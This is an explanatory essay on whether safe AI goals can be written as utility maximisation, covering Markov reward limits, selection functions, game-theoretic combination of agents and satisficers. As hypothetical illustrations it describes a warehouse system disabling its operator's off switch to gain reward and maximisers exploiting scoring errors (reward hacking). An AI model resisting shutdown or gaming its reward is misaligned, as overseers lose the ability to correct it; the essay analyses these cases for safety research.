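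*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this form adds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If preferences over whole histories satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function on histories, and we can define each step's reward as the change in utility it brings. These rewards add up to the utility of the history, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

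Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward. When we put the same extra step in front of two possible futures, the axiom allows the preference between them to weaken or disappear, but never to reverse.

A common office rule, that different people must approve an order and its payment, breaks this axiom. Suppose the warehouse system sends each order to one of two managers, Ana or Ben, for approval, and then sends the payment to one of them. If Ana approved the order, Ben should approve the payment, and if Ben approved the order, Ana should. Changing who approves the order therefore reverses the preference about who approves the payment.

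We can check directly that no Markov reward works. Let A₁ and B₁ be the rewards for asking Ana or Ben to approve the order, A₂ and B₂ the corresponding rewards for the payment, and γ the discount factor.

| Order, then payment | Allowed? | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben | yes | A₁ + γB₂ |
| Ben, Ana | yes | B₁ + γA₂ |
| Ana, Ana | no | A₁ + γA₂ |
| Ben, Ben | no | B₁ + γB₂ |

The two allowed totals add up to A₁ + B₁ + γA₂ + γB₂, and so do the two forbidden ones. So the two allowed histories cannot both score higher than both forbidden ones, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

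This is the counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), with managers in place of abstract actions. They use it to show that Markov rewards cannot capture every set of acceptable policies, every ordering of policies or every ordering of histories. A utility function on whole histories can capture this pattern by giving 1 to the allowed histories and 0 to the others. A Markov reward can also capture it if the state records who approved the order, but Abel and colleagues take the states as given.

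The failure also occurs outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues give a fast method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They applied it to small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one.

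Still, the example does not show that a reward maximiser must break the company's rule. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. We could give the system a reward of 1 for asking Ana about orders and 1 for asking Ben about payments. It would then follow the rule by always using two different people.

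Skalse and Abate nevertheless want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because in complex environments training seldom finds the best one. Under the reward in the example, asking Ben and then Ana is allowed but scores 0, while asking Ana twice is forbidden but scores 1. A partly trained system could raise its score by moving from an allowed policy to a forbidden one, so the objection matters for systems that learn, though it doesn't affect an ideal maximiser.

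### Several goals, and caution about risk

Skalse and Abate apply the stricter standard to agents with several goals, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can produce the right ranking of policies only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single reward therefore cannot express lexicographic priorities, except in trivial cases. It also cannot express the instruction to raise one reward to a fixed level and then maximise another, which is a natural way to write "be safe enough, then be useful".

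Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion. We might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this preference by maximising the expected value of a curved function of the total, such as its square root. With the square root, the safe policy scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. They prove that when the discount factor is at least one half, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across all conceivable histories. Intuitively, this is because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward does not record.

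The risk-averse agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on the whole history, so it is not a counterexample to the critics' claims. An agent that maximises the lowest of its expected scores, however, is not an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose one policy has expected scores of 1 and 0 on two goals and another has 0 and 1. Both have a lowest score of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. But it prefers tossing a coin to choose between them over either policy, because the toss gives an expected score of a half on each goal. No expected-utility maximiser could have these preferences, because if two policies have equal expected utility, a coin toss between them has that same expected utility.

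*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. It places one above another if, in every environment, the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. The table lists five of the 17, from least to most expressive, with examples from the warehouse.

| Way of stating the goal | A goal that the row above cannot express |
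| --- | --- |
| Sum of Markov rewards | |
| Rewards with a finite memory ("reward machine") | Have different people approve the order and the payment |
| Expected utility of the whole history | Never use the unauthorised account, however long the system runs |
| Any number for each distribution over histories | Have at least a 50% chance of full shelves, with no preference beyond that |
| Any ranking of policies | Put safety first and deliveries second |

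In the third row, a policy that uses the account with any fixed chance above zero each day will almost certainly use it eventually. Someone who only wants this never to happen therefore considers all such policies equally bad, and only a chance of exactly zero better. Discounted rewards cannot represent this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes their expected total only slightly.

The 50% goal matters more for the dispute because it is a simple form of mild optimisation. Suppose utility depends only on whether the shelves end up full, and let p be the probability that they do. Expected utility is then p times the utility of full shelves plus (1 − p) times the utility of empty ones, which is a straight line when plotted against p. An agent with no preference between probabilities above 50% needs this line to be flat above 50%. But a straight line that is flat in one part is flat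 everywhere, so the agent would not care whether the shelves were full.

The agent does maximise a function that gives 1 to every policy with at least a 50% chance and 0 to the others. But that function assigns utility to a whole distribution over histories, which goes beyond the usual meaning of "expected-utility maximiser". A critic who wants to keep the usual meaning must find another maximiser that is equally mild.

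Even when a goal can be stated, it may not be possible to train an agent to pursue it. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms are generally intractable to optimise. The lexicographic form does fairly well in this respect. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, some policy is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise. When an agent instead maximises one reward subject to a limit on the expected value of another, the best policy may depend on the starting state and may need to randomise.

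### Goals about what could happen

In Skalse and Abate's last class, utility again depends on the whole task. An ordinary reward depends on what happens, but some instructions concern what could happen. One of their examples is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. They call such goals modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

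In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal goal, such as staying able to return. The designer works out which states the agent could return from and penalises entering the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does this in every environment, unless the goal does not really depend on what is possible. If someone locks a door, a state the agent could once return from may become a dead end, and the original reward still won't penalise entering it. Abel and colleagues have a similar result for sets of acceptable policies. Sometimes each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits them all.

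This could matter for safety because developers often train an agent in a simulation and then use it elsewhere. Skalse and Abate suggest telling such an agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, in case the simulation makes those states look less risky than they are. Their modal reward function takes a description of the environment as an extra input, so the same function can give different rewards in different environments. An agent that maximises this reward is still a maximiser, but it needs to know, or learn, what its other actions would have made possible.

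## Rewriting any rule as maximisation, and what is lost

If utility may depend on the whole task, any pattern of choices by a single agent maximises some utility function. The critics' strongest formal result extends this to interacting agents. Hedges and colleagues, who developed the framework, prove that any game between agents with total selection functions has a counterpart played by ordinary maximisers, with the same equilibria.

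### Turning selection functions into payoffs

In a game, each player chooses a move, and an outcome function gives the combined result. If we hold the other players' moves fixed, each player faces an ordinary task. A combination of moves is a selection equilibrium if each player's selection function accepts their move in the task that the others' moves create. A Nash equilibrium, the standard notion for maximisers, is a combination in which no player could raise their payoff by changing only their own move.

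Hedges and colleagues call their translation "compiling", after the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions. It keeps the players and their moves but replaces the outcomes with payoffs. A player gets 1 if their selection function accepts their move in the task they face, and 0 if it does not. The Nash equilibria of this new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the old one, and the proof has two steps:

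1. Suppose the moves form a selection equilibrium. Every player then gets 1. No payoff is higher than 1, so nobody can gain by changing, and the moves also form a Nash equilibrium.
2. Suppose the moves do not form a selection equilibrium. Some player then gets 0. Because that player's selection function is total, it accepts some other move in the same task. Switching to that move does not alter the task, which depends only on what the others do, so the player's payoff rises from 0 to 1. The moves are therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

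The second step fails for a rule that sometimes accepts nothing, such as the second-best rule when every option has the same outcome. The agent's payoff would be 0 whatever it did, so it could not improve it and would count as being in equilibrium, even though its rule rejects every move.

### Three judges and a vote

The main example is a beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces other readers would pick. Three judges each vote for contestant A or B, and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 follow the fixpoint rule, like the judge in the last section, so each wants only to have voted for the winner. The table shows the compiling recipe applied to all eight combinations of votes, with judge 1's vote first.

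| Votes | Winner | Judge 1's payoff | Judge 2's payoff | Judge 3's payoff | Equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| AAB | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| ABA | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| ABB | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| BAA | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| BAB | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| BBA | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| BBB | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

In AAB, the other two judges have voted for A, so A wins whatever judge 3 does. The fixpoint rule accepts only a vote for A, so judge 3 gets 0 for voting for B. In ABB, the other two votes are split, so judge 3's vote decides the winner. The rule accepts either vote, so judge 3 gets 1.

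Judges 2 and 3 agree in all four equilibria, so judge 1's vote has no effect. BAA and BBB are therefore equilibria even though judge 1 votes for the contestant they like less. Hedges and colleagues consider these two implausible, but the compiled game reproduces them along with the others, as the theorem guarantees.

The payoffs leave out judge 1's preference for A, which was in the original description. Judge 1 gets 1 in BBB even though B has won, and the 1 means only that judge 1 had no better move. When Hedges and colleagues present this example, they instead base judge 1's payoff on whether A wins, which gives 0 in ABB and BBB. Their version has the same equilibria and keeps judge 1's preference.

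The payoffs also fit only one voting rule. Suppose the organisers decide that B needs a unanimous vote and that A wins otherwise. In ABB, A now wins, so judges 2 and 3 have voted for the loser. The old table still gives them a payoff of 1 each and still lists ABB as an equilibrium. To correct the table, an analyst has to recalculate it by applying the judges' selection functions to the new voting rule. The selection functions do not change, which Hedges and colleagues count as a main advantage of their approach.

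Some utility functions still work after the change, such as "1 if A wins" for judge 1 and "1 for voting for the winner" for the other two. But the compiling recipe does not produce these functions, so someone has to think of them.

Compiling also adds payoffs, which determine how players respond to chance. Hedges and colleagues welcome this because every finite game between maximisers has an equilibrium if players may randomise, whereas a game between selection functions may have none. Suppose judge 1 wants A, judge 2 wants B and only judge 3 wants to back the winner. The compiled game then has equilibria in which judges 1 and 2 vote for their favourites and judge 3 chooses at random, with any probabilities.

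However, these responses to chance depend on the choice of 1 and 0 as payoffs. Suppose that judge 2 in the original example thinks there is a 40% chance that both other judges will vote for A and a 60% chance that both will vote for B. With the payoffs in the table, judge 2 votes for B. If the payoff for joining two votes for A were 2 instead of 1, the four equilibria would stay the same, but judge 2 would vote for A, because the expected payoff would be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. The original selection function does not determine which vote is right, because it covers only tasks in which the judge knows what each vote would lead to.

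### The twitching robot

A similar construction works for a single agent that acts over time. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) starts from any policy that specifies an action for every possible history. It then defines a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy specifies and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises this function.

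Shah gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither has a goal in any ordinary sense, but both perfectly maximise some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever it actually causes and 0 to anything else.

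The construction can go wrong when an agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose the warehouse system's policy is to order stock every day and to let the operator switch it off. The operator tries to do so on day 3 of a 30-day month. If the system follows the policy, it earns 1 on each of the three days, for a total of 3. If it disables the switch, it earns nothing on day 3 but can follow the policy for the remaining 27 days, for a total of 29. A function meant to describe a system that accepts shutdown would therefore reward resisting it. The designer can fix this by giving no reward after the first departure from the policy, so that resisting earns only 2.

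Shah was responding to the argument that a superintelligent AI would have to look like an expected-utility maximiser and would therefore be dangerous. Shah replied that every possible behaviour looks like maximisation of some utility function, so the description is "a vacuous constraint" and does not show that the AI would be dangerous. Shah was not defending maximisers as a design, and accepted that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitches. Shah argued only that intelligence alone does not imply goals.

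The reader who objected to Nardo's sequence used a similar observation to question whether safety needs anything other than maximisers. If "maximiser" covers every policy, then some maximisers are certainly safe. But Nardo's satisficers are then maximisers too once they settle on a policy, so the claim that maximisers would do instead is no objection to building them. The original worry was about a narrower group, agents that maximise a fairly simple function of outcomes, such as whether the shelves are full.

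Shah makes a similar distinction. An agent that calculates with an explicitly stored utility function must store a relatively simple one, and Shah expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. Small errors also become dangerous when goals are simple, because an error in a broad concept, such as what counts as human welfare, can affect everything the agent does. If a function instead lists acceptable histories one by one and wrongly includes one in which someone stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe.

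### The same dispute in ethics

Philosophers have argued about a similar rewriting for decades. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if its outcome is the best available. Its opponents point to acts that seem wrong despite having the best outcome, such as breaking a promise to do slightly more good. In 1993 James Dreier described a general reply, which is to treat whatever the rival theory considers relevant as part of the outcome. A broken promise then counts as a bad outcome in itself. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" a theory.

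The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the rewritten theory to give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original in every possible world. This is stricter than the requirement for compiling, since a compiled game has to match the original under only one set of rules.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that some theories fail the test. Brown treats an outcome as an entire possible world and defines consequentialism as the view that a single complete ranking of worlds determines which acts are right. A theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

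- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same set of possible worlds, the same choices are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every situation contains at least one right act.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

The second condition is totality, which the compiling theorem also requires. Dominance is equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, so for a single agent, Brown's result is Arrow's theorem about choices from menus, applied to ethics.

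One theory that fails is that an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the available totals are 80, 100 and 120, an act must reach 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the totals are 60, 80 and 100, an act must reach only 80, so 80 and 100 are both right. This violates dominance, because 80 is wrong in the first case and right in the second, although 100 is available in both.

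A consequentialiser could reply that the value of 80 depends on the alternatives. Brown rejects this because there would no longer be one thing that everybody ought to maximise. Many sets of relative values would also fit the theory equally well, and nothing would single out one of them as "the good". Compiled payoffs depend on the task in much the same way, so by Brown's standard they do not show that a player maximises any one thing.

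We could also avoid this problem by including the list of alternatives in the description of each world. No world could then appear in two different situations, so dominance would never apply. Brown concedes a similar point about agent neutrality, which imposes no constraint if two people can never face the same worlds. But we could learn nothing about a new situation from such a ranking, because every world in that situation would also be new.

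Even a simple prohibition is awkward to rewrite as maximisation. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the usual method for a ban on lying. Each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies, and the values may differ between people and between times. The differences between times matter because someone who simply wanted to minimise their own lies might tell one today to avoid telling two tomorrow. Similarly, a warehouse system with a penalty for every unauthorised payment might make one now to prevent itself from making two next week. For the penalty to work like a ban, each day's utility function must penalise only that day's payments, so the system maximises a different function every day.

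*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard rivals such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist being rewritten this way. Even when a theory can be rewritten, Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, the result lacks the appeal of consequentialism. Consequentialism is compelling, on this account, because it judges actions only by their outcomes, and so treats killing and letting die as equivalent. A rewritten theory that ranks killing as worse loses that appeal. Something similar seems true of AI. The case for worrying about maximisers assumed that they care about outcomes and will use any effective means, and a utility function that rewards particular acts need not produce such an agent.

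### How many bits a rule takes

Nardo's claim that real-number payoffs take infinitely many bits to store also helps show what rewriting achieves. The reader's reply answers this claim for choices between finitely many certain outcomes, because a ranking of those outcomes is enough.

Lotteries require more bits, because preferences between them depend on the sizes of the utilities, but the number of bits can still be finite. Suppose that probabilities come only in whole percentages, and that the commuter likes arriving on time best and arriving late least. If arriving late has utility 0 and arriving on time has utility 1, every comparison between lotteries depends on whether the utility of arriving early is above, below or equal to some fraction with a denominator of at most 100. There are 3,043 such fractions between 0 and 1, which allow 6,087 patterns of preference, and 13 bits are enough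 to distinguish them. Nardo's claim does hold for arbitrary real numbers, most of which have no finite description, but an agent running on a computer cannot use those.

For the warehouse's five forecasts and five possible sales figures, complete tables would have these sizes:

| What the table specifies | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| One task | 12 |
| A utility function on outcomes | 10 |
| A utility function on options and outcomes together | at most 125 |
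| A selection function | 15,625 |
| A 0-or-1 utility function for every task | 15,625 |

The last two sizes are equal because the tables are identical. For each of the 3,125 tasks and each of the five options, the selection function specifies whether the agent accepts the option, and the utility function gives the same answer as a 1 or a 0, so rewriting the rule as maximisation only relabels it.

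These tables grow quickly. With ten forecasts and ten sales figures, a selection function takes 12.5 gigabytes to store, while a ranking of the ten outcomes takes 27 bits. The compiled game for the contest has 24 payoffs with three judges and about 44 million with 21, although each judge's selection function still fits in 8 bits. In Shah's construction, if the warehouse system sees one of ten stock levels each day and chooses among four actions, the table needs about 10⁴⁸ entries for the thirtieth day alone.

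In practice, a programmer would write a short program instead. The fixpoint rule takes one line of code, and so does assigning utility 1 to whatever that rule accepts. Shah's utility function can likewise run the policy and check whether the agent's action matches. The function is then about as long as the policy, and a designer must already have the policy to write it.

An ordinary utility function needs only ten bits of ranking to determine what a maximiser accepts in all 3,125 forecasting tasks. An observer could learn the ranking from a few well-chosen tasks and then predict the agent's choices in the others. An observer who had filled in the 0-or-1 table for 100 tasks would still know nothing about the agent's choices in the other 3,025.

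### When "some utility function does it" is an answer

So when a critic says that some utility function would produce a given safe behaviour, the claim is informative if the critic can write the function down without first working out what the original rule would choose, and if the function still works when the task changes. "1 for voting for the winner" meets both conditions, so it is a real answer to the claim that a maximiser cannot behave like judges 2 and 3.

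The utility function "1 for doing whatever a system that accepts shutdown would do" meets neither condition. To evaluate it, a designer would already have to know how such a system behaves in every situation, which is the problem the designer was trying to solve. The compiling theorem and Shah's construction guarantee only that functions of this kind exist, so they do not refute premise (3), which says that no suitable utility function yields the same behaviour. To refute it, a critic still has to produce a particular function that is suitable.

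The same demand applies to Nardo's side. Because the two tables are identical, the claim that some selection function accepts shutdown is as true, and as uninformative, as the claim that some utility function does. A designer needs a particular rule, short enough to write down, and a reason to expect that an agent following it will behave safely in situations nobody has checked.

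## When several agents are combined

Nardo's best reason for wanting a more general theory is that two maximisers together need not amount to a maximiser. When several agents act at once, they produce a joint choice, and the rule behind that choice may not be maximisation even if each agent maximises. A theory restricted to maximisers can therefore describe each member of such a group but not the group as an agent. Hedges's (2016) doctoral thesis on game theory had a similar aim, and it treats part of a game and a whole game as the same kind of object.

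### From separate rules to a joint rule

In a game g between two agents, Row picks an option x, Column picks an option y, and g gives an outcome for each pair (x, y). Each agent has a selection function, ρ for Row and κ for Column. Fixing y gives Row the task g(–, y), and fixing x gives Column the task g(x, –). If ρ accepts x and κ accepts y in those tasks, the pair is a selection equilibrium, as in the last section. Nardo calls it a higher-order Nash equilibrium. When both selection functions are argmax, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo points out that the definition assumes nothing about what the players believe. An economist might explain an equilibrium by the players' reasoning, a biologist by natural selection, and an engineer by how the systems were trained.

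The Nash sum of two rules, written ρ ⊕ κ, takes a game and returns all its equilibria:

(x, y) ∈ (ρ ⊕ κ)(g) exactly when x ∈ ρ(g(–, y)) and y ∈ κ(g(x, –)).

A pair of options is a single option for the two agents together, and a game is a task for them. The Nash sum is therefore also a selection function, so we can combine it with a third agent's rule in the same way. Ghani (2025) calls this operation the Nash product in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*.

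### Matching pennies

Nardo uses three games to show which properties a pair of agents can lack even when each agent has them. In matching pennies, each player puts down a coin. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they don't. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

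In every outcome, the loser would do better by turning their coin over. Two maximisers therefore have no equilibrium, and their Nash sum returns the empty set. Yet each always has an acceptable option when the other's coin is fixed.

With finitely many options, a maximiser always has at least one best option, whatever its utility function. The model predicts no choice for this pair, so the pair does not maximise anything, however finely we describe the outcomes. This is not decisive evidence for premise (1), because the gap is only in the model, and two real programs would still put down their coins. Ordinary game theory fills the gap by letting players randomise, and in equilibrium both toss their coins.

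Satisficers do not have this problem. A satisficer always accepts its anchor, so the pair of anchors is an equilibrium in every game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

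Two maximisers both defect and get 1 each. This outcome maximises neither player's payoff, and both would prefer mutual cooperation. Nardo concludes from this that the pair is not a utility maximiser.

This game alone doesn't quite prove that, because a single agent that wanted as many defections as possible would make the same choice. But if we swap the two unequal cells, so that a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets 3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

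In both games, each agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. To reproduce the pair's choices, a single maximiser would have to rank mutual defection above mutual cooperation in the original game and below it in the new one. No fixed utility function can do this, even if it depends on the joint option as well as the payoffs. The function would have to vary with the whole task.

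### Two children and two cookies

Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and each has a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. Otherwise each child keeps one cookie. If we count trouble as −1, the payoffs are:

| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angelica awake | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Angelica asleep | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

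The only equilibrium is for both children to stay awake. If both are asleep, Angelica gains by waking up and stealing the second cookie. Yet the outcome is one cookie each whether both sleep or both stay awake. Each child judges options only by their outcomes, so each is consequentialist in the sense defined earlier. But the pair accepts one joint option and rejects another with the same outcome.

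A quantifier would lose this difference, as with the fixpoint rule, so it would have to allow both children to sleep. *Higher-Order Game Theory* found the same weakness in a version of the beauty contest where all three judges want to vote for the winner. Quantifiers accept all eight combinations of votes, while selection functions accept only the two unanimous ones.

Nardo wonders whether there is "something deep" here about groups following rules of conduct when their members care only about consequences. But Nardo's earlier point about counting the choice itself as a consequence weakens this idea, because the pair counts as consequentialist again if the outcome includes who is awake. The pair is still not a maximiser with a fixed utility function, because the altered prisoner's dilemma rules that out even when outcomes include the joint option.

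### Would a satisficer cooperate?

Nardo asks whether a satisficer would cooperate with a quantiliser in the prisoner's dilemma. The answer depends on the satisficer's anchor. If the anchor is to defect, the satisficer accepts only defection, since cooperating always gives it a lower payoff. If the anchor is to cooperate, it accepts both options.

Suppose a quantiliser's trusted baseline cooperates 90% of the time, and the quantiliser picks at random from the top half of options, weighted by that baseline. Defection ranks higher, so the top half is made up of the full 10% for defection and 40% for cooperation. The quantiliser therefore cooperates 80% of the time. If it picked from only the top tenth, it would always defect.

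Now let this quantiliser, picking from the top half, meet a satisficer whose anchor is to cooperate:

| What the satisficer does | Chance that both cooperate | Satisficer's average payoff | Quantiliser's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes its anchor | 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Takes the better-paid option | 0% | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The satisficer's rule permits both rows, so the two agents may well cooperate, but the framework does not determine whether they will. Against a maximiser, the same satisficer gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

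A critic can point to a maximiser that cooperates more reliably: an agent that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating raises that sum from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the other defects, so the agent always cooperates. Its utility function takes one line to write and still makes sense when the payoffs change, so it meets the conditions from the last section.

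Nardo's worked example gives the players different decision theories. Causal decision theory judges an option by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory judges it by what choosing it would indicate. One player is an evidential satisficer with cooperation as its anchor, the other is a causal maximiser, and Nardo assumes they are almost certain to choose alike. The satisficer compares mutual cooperation, worth 2, with mutual defection, worth 1, and accepts only cooperation. The maximiser defects, so by Nardo's account the satisficer gets 0 and the maximiser gets 3.

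A commenter correctly objected that Nardo had also said to discard any pair in which the two choose differently, which would leave no answer. An evidential maximiser would also cooperate in this example, so the cooperation comes from the decision theory and not from satisficing. Nardo describes this part of the post as speculative.

### What this adds about groups of AI systems

Combining selection functions always gives another selection function, but nothing about how a group will behave follows from this. Any rule that assigns a set of joint options to each game is a selection function, including "return the worst equilibrium". Nardo conceded that the result is trivial, but it is still a fair reason to choose the definition, which then covers many agents as well as one.

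All three of Nardo's games involve only maximisers, and the Nash sum of maximisers gives exactly their Nash equilibria. Ordinary game theory therefore makes the same predictions without treating the group as a single agent. It has also long explained how groups can do badly even when each member reasons well. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Game Theory* describes soldiers who each see that staying to fight is pointless if the battle will be lost and unnecessary if it will be won without them. If they all expect the others to reason this way, they flee before the enemy attacks.

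People who study conflict between AI systems can use the same tools. In an interview with AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, Caspar Oesterheld suggested that conflicts like those between today's states could occur with AI making some of the decisions, and that AI could add new problems such as arms races. Both could happen even if all the agents maximise utility.

The general framework is more useful when the members are not maximisers, because it shows that a safety property of one agent may not carry over to a group. Suppose two satisficers play the prisoner's dilemma, and both have cooperation as their anchor. Each accepts either option, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. Each then does at least as well as it would have done by cooperating against a defector, but both get 1, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. If a human had approved the anchors, both agents could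 still end up worse off than if they had followed them.

When agents that accept any option close to their best are combined, they can do much worse than maximisers. Suppose two warehouse systems can each book a shared delivery. If both book, each saves £100. If only one books, it gets a 50p voucher and the other gets nothing. Two maximisers would both book. But if each system accepts anything within £1 of its best option, it is also an equilibrium for neither to book, because a system that booked alone would gain only 50p. Each system would then miss the £100 saving.

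For any selection function, we can define a looser version that accepts an option if the original would accept it after we changed each payoff in the task by at most ε. Ghani proves that, with finitely many options, loosening two selection functions separately and then combining them gives the same equilibria as combining them first and then loosening the result. Errors in the payoffs therefore do not build up when we combine agents.

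The warehouse example is consistent with this, because changing the payoffs by 25p is enough to create an equilibrium between maximisers in which neither books. But the theorem limits only how much the payoffs must change to justify a choice, not how much worse the outcome may be. Ordinary game theory also covers agents that accept near-best options, under the name "epsilon-equilibrium". For other rules that always accept at least one option, the compiling theorem provides maximisers that have the same equilibria.

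The Nash sum also assumes that each agent takes the others' choices as given. Agents that could make binding agreements would probably both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a short note, Nardo models a single person as a negotiation between an introvert and an extrovert. The introvert likes staying home best, then a walk with a friend, then a dinner party, and the extrovert ranks them in reverse. They may compromise on the walk. If staying home is no longer possible, the walk becomes the introvert's favourite and the extrovert's least favourite, and they may choose the party. That choice would violate Sen's contraction property, so a group that bargains may also fail to choose like a single maximiser.

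Agents that act in turn are harder to combine. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) separates the structure of a game from the players' selection functions because most ways of building larger structures do not carry over correctly to those functions. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar separation and uses one framework for both games and neural network training.

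That connection to training matters for mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a model that is itself an optimiser, possibly with a different goal. At the end of the second post, Nardo hoped to publish on mesa-optimisation, sequential choice and models with probabilities by the next day. The mesa-optimisation post does not seem to have appeared. In November 2026, Nardo's page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research linked to LessWrong, listed a later essay on the mathematics of uncertainty but no post on mesa-optimisation. The Nash sum cannot simply be used as a theory of mesa-optimisation, because it describes agents whose options are given in advance, whereas training determines what kind of agent the model becomes.

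## Satisficers, quantilisers and other limited optimisers

A utility function that counts only full shelves leaves out most of what the company cares about. The warehouse system would still do little harm if it ordered sensibly and stopped there, but argmax always selects the highest-scoring plan, however extreme. Several proposals therefore keep the imperfect utility function and change how hard the agent optimises it.

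### Why maximisers find the errors

Suppose the correct scores for a million plans all lie between 0 and 100, and the system gets every score right except one, which is 1,000 points too high. The average error is only a thousandth of a point, but argmax picks the plan with the wrong score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the system overrates it, and argmax selects for both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

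Noise in the scores is one form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds three more: acting on the measure may not affect the goal behind it, the link between them may hold in ordinary cases but break in extreme ones, and someone may deliberately game the measure. These forms tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. An agent that behaves well in tests with weak optimisation may therefore fail under stronger optimisation, for reasons the tests could not have revealed.

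### Satisficers

Suppose the warehouse system accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of full shelves. If such a plan exists and the system's estimates are right, this rule guarantees that chance and nothing else. The chance was 93% with the off switch working and 95% with it disabled, so both plans are acceptable, as is buying up the region's supply. A minimum excludes poor plans but not extreme ones. Raising it can make matters worse, because a minimum of 94% would exclude the plan that leaves the switch working.

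A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on something outside the rule, such as the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with routine plans and takes the first that is good enough, it will probably behave well. It could also meet its minimum by building a maximiser to do the work, a problem covered in a later section.

When outcomes are certain, a maximiser whose utility stops rising at a target is indifferent between all plans that reach it, just like a satisficer. When outcomes are uncertain, the maximiser still has reason to make success more likely. The original warehouse system is a maximiser of this kind, since nothing is worth more than full shelves, and it still orders the tenth backup shipment to make them slightly more likely. Unlike this maximiser, a satisficer may stop at 90%, though its rule does not require it to.

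### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project, whose researchers include Jobst Heitzig, tries to avoid this problem by giving the agent an exact target for the average result. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates the method with a household robot that buys apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market or take the bus. Walking always gets it there in time, but the bus gets it there only two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market, it buys either three apples or six.

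The robot first works out which average numbers of apples each option allows. Walking allows any average from 3 to 6, the bus any from 2 to 4, and staying at home only 0. If the target is 3.5, both walking and the bus can meet it, so the robot can choose between them by tossing a coin. It then adjusts the target to fit the option it has taken.

| Option taken | Where 3.5 lies in its range | New target at the market | What the robot buys |
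| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | One sixth of the way from 3 to 6 | 3.5 | Six apples with probability 1/6, otherwise three |
| Bus | Three quarters of the way from 2 to 4 | 5.25 | Six apples with probability 3/4, otherwise three |

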